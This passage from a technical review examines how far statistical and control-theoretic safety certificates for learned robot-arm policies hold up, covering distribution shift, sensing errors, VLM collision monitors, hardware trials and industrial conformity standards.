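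With N = 500 and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is 9.2 percentage points even when P and P₀ are the same. For their final results, Ren and colleagues use a tighter version of the formula, which guaranteed an average success rate of at least 93.0% for grasping mugs. The adjusted policies succeeded with 98.4% of 500 new simulated mugs, compared with 83.3% before the adjustment. On a real Franka arm, they succeeded in 74 of 75 attempts.

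Pushing boxes went less well. For the easier version, the guaranteed success rate was 88.8%, and the rate in simulation was 93.7%. On the real arm, three sets of 15 attempts had success rates of 80%, 87% and 93%, so two fell below the guaranteed rate. Small samples could explain this, but the researchers suspect imperfect depth images and differences in how real boxes move. The theorem doesn't cover either problem, because all N environments came from a simulator.

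For a finished policy, a separate test is usually better than PAC-Bayes. The binomial bound for the 500 new mugs guarantees about 96.5% success at the same 99% confidence. However, PAC-Bayes doesn't require setting aside those extra environments.

### When the table changes

All these guarantees assume that deployment resembles the test. An engineer who tested the ice-pouring policy without the red object, for example, would have certified a success rate of at least 64%, but adding that object would have reduced actual success to about 8%.

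It is hard to predict which changes will hurt a policy's performance. In simulation, Vincent and colleagues found that recolouring a can and the floor badly hurt one diffusion policy, while recolouring a cube hardly affected another. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a vision-language-action policy succeeded in 74% of household tasks with clear images, but in 55%, 23% and 0% as blur increased. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) introduced changes during the rollout, and average success fell from 97.5% to 72.2% for one recent policy and from 64.6% to 36.4% for an older one. These success rates don't show how many of the extra failures were dangerous.

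People also react to the robot, which creates what Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call a chicken-and-egg problem. An engineer measures how people move near a slow arm, finds that a small margin is enough, and lets the arm move faster. People then move differently, and the margin no longer has the promised coverage. Retraining the policy has a similar effect even when nobody is nearby. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) states that a conformal threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data.

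A modest difference between test and real conditions weakens the certificate. Suppose a policy violates the constraint in 5% of test rollouts but 10% of real ones. A test of 30 rollouts has no violations 21% of the time, and the engineer then reports an upper bound of 9.5% on the violation rate. That is below the real rate of 10%, so the confidence falls from 95% to 79%.

### What a robust bound costs

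Robust versions keep the guarantee if the engineer can put an upper limit on the change in advance. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager assume that the real violation rate exceeds the test rate by at most some amount, and add that amount to the binomial bound. If it is 5 percentage points, 30 clean rollouts give a bound of 14.5% instead of 9.5%. A million clean rollouts would still give slightly more than 5%, so more testing can't make up for not knowing how the kitchen differs from the laboratory.

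Robust conformal prediction widens the margin instead. If new conditions can increase each position error by at most 1 cm, adding 1 cm to the threshold preserves its coverage. To keep the addition small, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, train a generative model to produce calibration scores for the conditions the robot currently observes, such as how fast nearby obstacles move sideways, and add a margin for the model's errors. In ten simulated traffic environments, both versions with this added margin met the 90% safety target. A planner with fixed calibration data often collided when it couldn't update its plan, and synthetic data without the extra margin didn't fully prevent collisions. Updating the plan during the run prevented many collisions even when the margins were too small.

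The weak point is still the size of the permitted change, which Rahaman and colleagues say nobody can know without prior knowledge. They estimate it from some data collected under the new conditions, or from the most similar conditions they have seen. Neither method helps much with something truly new, such as the first clear glass on a table that has only had mugs.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues account for people who react to the robot by assuming that a person's path changes at most in proportion to a change in the robot's commands. If changing the speed by 1 cm/s can shift a hand by at most 2 cm, a plan that differs by 3 cm/s needs 6 cm more margin. The engineer can therefore update the plan in small steps and recalibrate after each. The researchers tested this on simulated pedestrians and a quadcopter. A real person might break the assumption by ignoring an arm at one speed and snatching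 a hand away at a slightly higher one.

### Why flawed demonstrations don't spoil the bound

A bound measured on the finished policy is valid however the policy was trained, because the test estimates the true violation rate q, which already includes any effect of the demonstrations. If a policy learned from its demonstrators to brush a glass in a fifth of its rollouts, a test of 30 rollouts will typically contain about six contacts and give an upper bound of 36%. That certificate is valid, and it gives the engineer reason not to use the policy. RAIL's certificate, by contrast, relies on an acceleration limit taken from the demonstrations.

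PAC-Bayes bounds also remain valid with poor demonstrations. But poor demonstrations give a worse starting distribution, so the policies either fail more often or need more adjustment, and either one weakens the guarantee.

However, the test data must not come from the demonstrations. Small copying errors take the robot away from the states the demonstrators visited, so a margin calibrated on held-out demonstrations may be too small for the policy's rollouts.

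The demonstrators' standards can also affect the test results through the labels that mark which rollouts contain a violation. If the people who thought a wobbling glass was fine also score the test, they may label all 30 rollouts clean even though the policy touched a glass in six.

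## How well the assumptions hold on real robots

If a filter certifies that the gripper will stay at least 5 cm from a wine glass, but the camera overestimates the distance by 3 cm, the true gap may be only 2 cm. This can happen even when the filter works as its proof describes.

Most certificates share several assumptions, including accurate positions, and engineers can check each one separately. Independent tests are rare, though, so much of the evidence comes from the teams that built the filters.

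### Where the objects are

Camera estimates were good enough in one small hardware test. For *X-Safe*, researchers had an xArm7 robot arm work around a cylinder on a table. They located the cylinder with a calibrated camera, enlarged its modeled shape by the 2 mm calibration error, and saw no collisions in 20 runs. A single cylinder on a flat table is an easy case, so the test is weak evidence that camera estimates would be good enough for clear glass or a crowded table.

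The real-arm version of VLPSA maps its surroundings with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. These sensors also detect the arm itself, so the software discards any reading within a few centimetres of the arm's estimated surface. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that this loses no information as long as no obstacle starts inside that zone and the arm keeps its distance. The map is therefore reliable only if the safety filter has kept the arm clear of obstacles so far, because a hand that enters the zone disappears from the map. Even in simulation, where the sensors had no noise, obstacles that no camera had detected were one cause of the remaining collisions.

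Engineers can also start from a given controller and determine how large an error it can tolerate. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) assumes that the error in the controller's position estimate takes the worst value within a stated bound at every moment, then computes every starting state from which such errors can cause a failure.

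Lin and colleagues' first example is a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. They measured the network's errors on test images and raised the bound on those errors until the verification failed. They could prove the aircraft safe with a bound that covered up to 99.68% of the errors. At 20 images per second, a 20-second run would still contain an average of 1.3 images with an error outside that bound. One such image would rarely send the aircraft off the runway, but the certificate would no longer apply.

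The second example is closer to the case of a cloned policy, because it compares an expert controller for a rover with a network trained to imitate that controller. The network's set of potentially unsafe states was consistently larger than the expert's. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to imitation errors and partly to loose bounds on the network's outputs.

Replacing the worst-case analysis of the expert with random testing missed many unsafe states, even with 10,000 simulated runs with random errors from each starting state. More runs would not have helped much, since the estimates had settled after the first 1,000. Random errors rarely all push in the same direction, but the errors of a badly calibrated camera do, for example when it places every glass 3 cm too far away in every frame.

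The method computes its answer on a grid with about 100 points along each dimension of the state. The rover's state has three dimensions, so its grid has about a million points at each time step. A seven-joint arm has a 14-dimensional state and would need about 10²⁸ points, which is too many to apply the method directly.

### Vision-language models as collision monitors

When geometric estimates are unreliable, a large vision-language model could monitor the camera feed and raise an alarm. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested this on simulated clips of a mobile robot with an arm sharing rooms with a person. In one task, the model had to classify the robot as safe, touching the scene, or touching the person. In the other, it had to warn of a collision before it happened. Each task had 450 clips, split equally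 among the three answers.

The table gives results for models and one human expert who saw the same camera views. Each score is the F1 measure, which penalises both misses and false alarms, averaged over the three answers. A near miss is a clip in which the robot and person come close but don't touch.

| Monitor | Current state | Early warning | Near misses that caused an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
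| GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 47.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2% | 48.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3% | 40.8% | 34.0% |
| Human expert | 74.1% | 75.3% | 22.2% |

Adding depth images did not reliably help, and no model scored above 56.2% on the first task or 51.2% on the second with any combination of inputs.

Results were weakest for contact with furniture, walls and other parts of the scene, a category that would include a wine glass. Accuracy on these clips averaged 21.5% across all models and inputs, which is worse than guessing. About half the time a model failed to warn of a collision with the scene, it warned about the person instead. In some clips a wall filled the arm camera's view, and the model still reported no contact because no overlap or damage was visible.

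Wang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5.5 could distinguish safe moments from near-collisions in real recordings of a mobile robot among people. Its accuracy was 52%, about the same as a coin toss. The model applied the distance threshold consistently, since its answers matched its own distance estimates in 49 of 50 clips, but those estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with the true distances.

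OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better, and a fixed camera above a table is an easier viewpoint than a camera on a moving robot. The human expert also found scene contact the hardest category, so some of the clips may not show enough to judge it. For now, the results are a reason not to replace a geometric distance check with such a model. They don't count against using one to name objects, as AEGIS does, because naming a glass doesn't require knowing how far away it is.

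### Tracking, delay and payload

The arm's actual motion differs slightly from the planned motion that the filter verified. RAIL has to predict where the arm will be when the next plan begins. On the real arm, Jung and colleagues used the policy's desired joint angles as the prediction and chose a delay by experiment to minimize the prediction error. This is sensible engineering, but it gives a typical error rather than the maximum error that the proof requires.

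VLPSA assumes that the arm's low-level controller follows velocity commands closely. This assumption sometimes failed in simulation because the simulator's collision shapes extend slightly beyond the visible objects. The arm would touch an invisible surface, lose accurate tracking and be pushed into an actual collision. Real objects don't have these invisible surfaces, but a real arm also tracks commands less accurately during contact, when accuracy matters most.

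People near a robot can move during the delay between sensing and filtering. VLPSA's laser scanners finish a sweep every 50 ms and its safety function updates every 25 ms, so a reading may be about 75 ms old before the filter uses it. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 12 cm in that time. The stereo cameras are faster, which helps if the hand is in view. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can handle obstacles only up to some speed, but they don't specify it.

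TAIL-Safe updates its visual scores at 10 Hz, but the arm receives commands at 20 Hz, so some decisions rely on scores up to 100 ms old. A gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels 5 cm in that time, which equals the margin in the example above.

An unexpected payload increases both stopping distance and impact energy. Suppose the moving part of an arm has an effective mass of 4.3 kg, and the certificate doesn't account for a 1.2 kg bottle in the gripper. With the same braking force, the deceleration drops from 2 m/s² to about 1.6 m/s², and a gripper moving at 0.5 m/s needs 8 cm to stop instead of 6.25 cm. Its kinetic energy at any given speed is also 28% higher. Römer and colleagues allow 0.265 J for contact with a hand that is free to move. A speed that just meets this limit without the bottle would give 0.34 J with it. None of the hardware trials in the table below is reported to have included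 an unexpected payload.

### How fast people move

Certificates for robot arms working near people assume a top speed for every part of the person's body, usually 1.6 m/s. In the earlier example, the robot took 0.35 seconds to react and stop. If the person reaches in at 2.5 m/s, their hand travels 32 cm farther in that time than it would at 1.6 m/s, and the robot arm may still be moving when the hand arrives.

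There is little evidence on how often this happens. Römer and colleagues varied how the person moved in their sorting task, including the speed, but don't report the speeds. They tried the feeding task with a real person only as a demonstration.

Ordinary recordings of people near robots may not fill the gap. In the real recordings that Wang and colleagues used, the participants deliberately avoided the robot. Someone who grabs a falling glass next to a moving gripper behaves very differently, and is most likely to exceed the assumed speed limit. An engineer who doubts the 1.6 m/s limit can choose a higher one, but the robot will then stop more often.

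### Held objects and wanted contact

Even with an accurate model of the scene, a constraint can leave out part of the harm. VLPSA protects a held object, but its proof assumes that the object doesn't move in the grip. On the real arm, Wilkinson and colleagues relax this assumption by enlarging the object's bounding box by the farthest they expect it to shift, then trimming the box where the sensors see empty space. An object that slips farther is outside the protected volume, and large slips caused some of the collisions in simulation. This approach would suit a bottle much better than a cable or a cloth, which can swing well outside any reasonable box.

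Filters also need exceptions for contact that the task requires. RAIL ignores contact between the gripper and the can it is supposed to pick up. VLPSA clears the target's bounding box from its map, so a wine glass stem inside that box disappears from the map too.

In a crowded cupboard, a robot may have to push things aside to reach anything. Jin, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Nudge*, therefore allow contact and restrict only its effects. In their tests, the robot must not tip a bottle by more than 15°.

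Their filter uses a neural network that assesses one bottle at a time from the hand's next position and the bottle's recent movements, both relative to where that bottle was a few steps earlier. The network's output should be negative if the bottle is going to tip too far. The recent movements help because a bottle that slides sideways when the hand pushes it forwards is probably pressing against another bottle. The filter takes the lowest output over all the bottles. If that value is negative, the filter samples other movements close to the proposed one and picks the closest with a non-negative value.

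Jin and colleagues trained the network in scenes with four bottles and tested it with up to 40, with 100 simulated runs for each number. The bottles weighed 1.3 to 2 kg and varied in friction, but the network could not observe their weight or friction. With the larger of two safety margins, no bottle tipped too far in scenes with 4 or 10 bottles, but some did with 20 and 40. In those failed runs, the largest tilt averaged 18–19°. When the hand simply pushed straight towards its goal, the corresponding averages were between 46° and 68°.

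This is a promising way to specify wanted contact, but it doesn't certify safety. The safety argument requires a margin of at least L·ε, where ε bounds the error in the learned model of how bottles move and L is how steeply the barrier changes with a bottle's position. Jin and colleagues didn't measure L or ε, and tried margins of 0.01 and 0.02. The simulated hand also moved only in a horizontal plane, and the filter received exact positions and tilts. They have not tested the method on a real arm.

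Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey of contact-rich tasks that a proof would be difficult because the equations of motion change abruptly when a hand touches an object or the object starts to slide. A single smooth barrier function that is valid before the change often fails after it. A force limit is even harder to prove because the force depends on the kind of contact.

### From the proof to the software

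A proof describes an idealised algorithm, and the program on the robot may differ from it. The best outside check of this is in *X-Safe*, which ran RAIL for 200 rollouts on the simulated can-moving task from RAIL's original paper, using the diffusion policy that Jung and colleagues had supplied.

| Method | Success | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy alone | 73.3% | 31.3% |
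| With RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% |
| With X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% |

The original paper reported no collisions with RAIL. The re-run in the *X-Safe* paper found collisions in 0.8% of time steps, or about ten steps per rollout. *X-Safe* doesn't give a cause, but either an assumption failed or the software differs from the algorithm. For example, the two teams may have used different shapes to detect collisions, or the arm may have exceeded the acceleration limit that RAIL takes from the demonstrations. The team that did the re-run was also testing its own competing filter, so a test by a third team would be useful.

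X-Safe also has gaps. At every step, it samples joint positions in a region around the current ones and checks each for a collision in a simulated copy of the scene. It then cuts away parts of the region until few of the remaining samples collide. By the theorem, at most 2% of the remaining region's volume is unsafe, with 99.5% confidence. The filter shortens the policy's action so that it ends inside this region.

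The 2% figure limits the probability of a collision only if the next position is like a random point in the region. A policy heading for a glass doesn't move to random points, and the unsafe part of the region is probably near the glass. The figure also applies to each step, so an average rollout of 1,057 steps could contain about 21 collisions, although the measured rate was far lower.

The published settings also use fewer samples than the theorem requires. The minimum is 2·ln(1/δ)/(ε·τ²), where δ is 0.005, ε is 0.02 and τ, a setting of the statistical test, is 0.5. That comes to about 2,120 samples, but the filter draws 1,024, for which the same formula gives a confidence of only 92%. The formula is conservative, so the true shortfall may be small. The theorem also doesn't cover the roughly 4% of time steps in which the filter ran out of time to verify a region and moved the arm towards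 the middle of an unverified one.

X-Safe had very few collisions in testing, so none of this makes it a bad filter. But the theorem adds less to that evidence than the word "guarantee" implies.

### Trials on real arms

The table below summarises the hardware evidence for the main methods. The last column gives the 95% upper bound, calculated with the binomial formula, on the share of rollouts with a violation.

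| Filter | Arm and rollouts | Demonstrations | How the filter sensed the scene | Violations | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAIL | Franka, number not given | 75, all safe | Depth camera and printed markers | None reported | None |
| VLPSA | Franka, number not given | 430, without obstacles | Laser scanners and stereo cameras | None reported | None |
| PACS | Franka, 30 in each of four conditions | 50 per task, safety not stated | Sensor for people not named | 0 | 9.5% per condition |
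| X-Safe | xArm7, 25 | 100, without obstacles | Obstacle position not estimated by camera | 0 | 11.3% |
| X-Safe | xArm7, 20 | Same 100 | Calibrated camera | 0 | 13.9% |
| LatentCBF | Franka, 60 | 215, with good and bad grasps | Camera images, without measured positions | 0 spills | 4.9% |
| TAIL-Safe | Franka, 50 on each of two tasks | 45 per task | Depth camera on the wrist | 0 failed tasks | 5.8% per task |

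The rows measure different things. TAIL-Safe's row counts failed tasks, so it omits any damage a robot does while completing a task. PACS's row counts violations according to the filter's own model, not actual contacts. Pooling all 120 PACS rollouts lowers the bound to 2.5%, but that bound applies only to the average violation rate over the four conditions.

Other trials give similar results. Huang and colleagues had 20 clean rollouts in each condition, which gives a bound of 13.9% per condition. Agarwal's 16 rollouts had 3 contacts, which gives a bound of 42%.

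These results are encouraging, particularly because the same arms often collided in every rollout without a filter. But the results can't establish the low violation rates that a hard constraint requires.

Only the LatentCBF trial used deliberately flawed demonstrations of manipulation, and LatentCBF has no formal certificate. Jung and colleagues used constraint-violating examples only in the simulated maze. The demonstrations for VLPSA and X-Safe are imperfect in a milder way, because they contain no obstacles and so never show a collision with one.

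None of these trials therefore tests the bottle task as described, with a certified filter on a real arm and a policy learned from people who brushed the glasses. The proofs for barrier and reachability filters suggest that such demonstrations would make the filter intervene more often and the robot complete fewer tasks, but would not cause more collisions. This could be tested fairly cheaply.

### Certificates and industrial conformity

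Even if all its assumptions hold, a certificate doesn't permit a company to install the robot. The certificate describes a mathematical model, and a barrier proof doesn't cover a frozen computer or a camera that someone has knocked out of position. Conformity assessment covers the whole machine, including its gripper, sensors, wiring and brakes, and what happens when one of them breaks. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, document the design, and show that the safety functions are reliable enough for the harm they prevent.

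ISO 10218 is the main international standard for industrial robots. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, added rules for robots that work beside people, and the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporates most of that material. Römer and colleagues take their two kinds of constraint, a separation limit and an energy limit, from the 2016 specification. Using these constraints is a good start, but it doesn't make an installation conform to the standard.

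The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body, rather than the manufacturer, to assess safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning, and machines that have such systems built in to perform a safety function. A cloned policy with no safety function isn't covered by this requirement, but a filter that relies on a trained network to locate people might be. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" includes a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale.

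Because of these requirements, a practical design would include a safety-rated stop that depends on neither the policy nor the filter. The stop uses simple sensors and duplicated electronics, and it can halt the arm when a person enters a marked zone, a joint moves too fast, or the main computer stops responding. It can also enforce some of the assumptions behind a certificate. For example, the safety electronics can enforce a gripper speed limit of 0.25 m/s that would otherwise be only an assumption.

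The stop can't detect whether an object is a wine glass or whether a bottle is open. A contact-force limit acts only after contact has begun, so it can reduce the harm to a hand but may be too late to protect a thin glass stem. Thumm and colleagues' simulation showed that a zone that stops the arm whenever anyone comes near also makes the arm almost useless for shared work. Stopping can also cause harm, since an abrupt emergency stop that protects someone's hand may well spill the wine.
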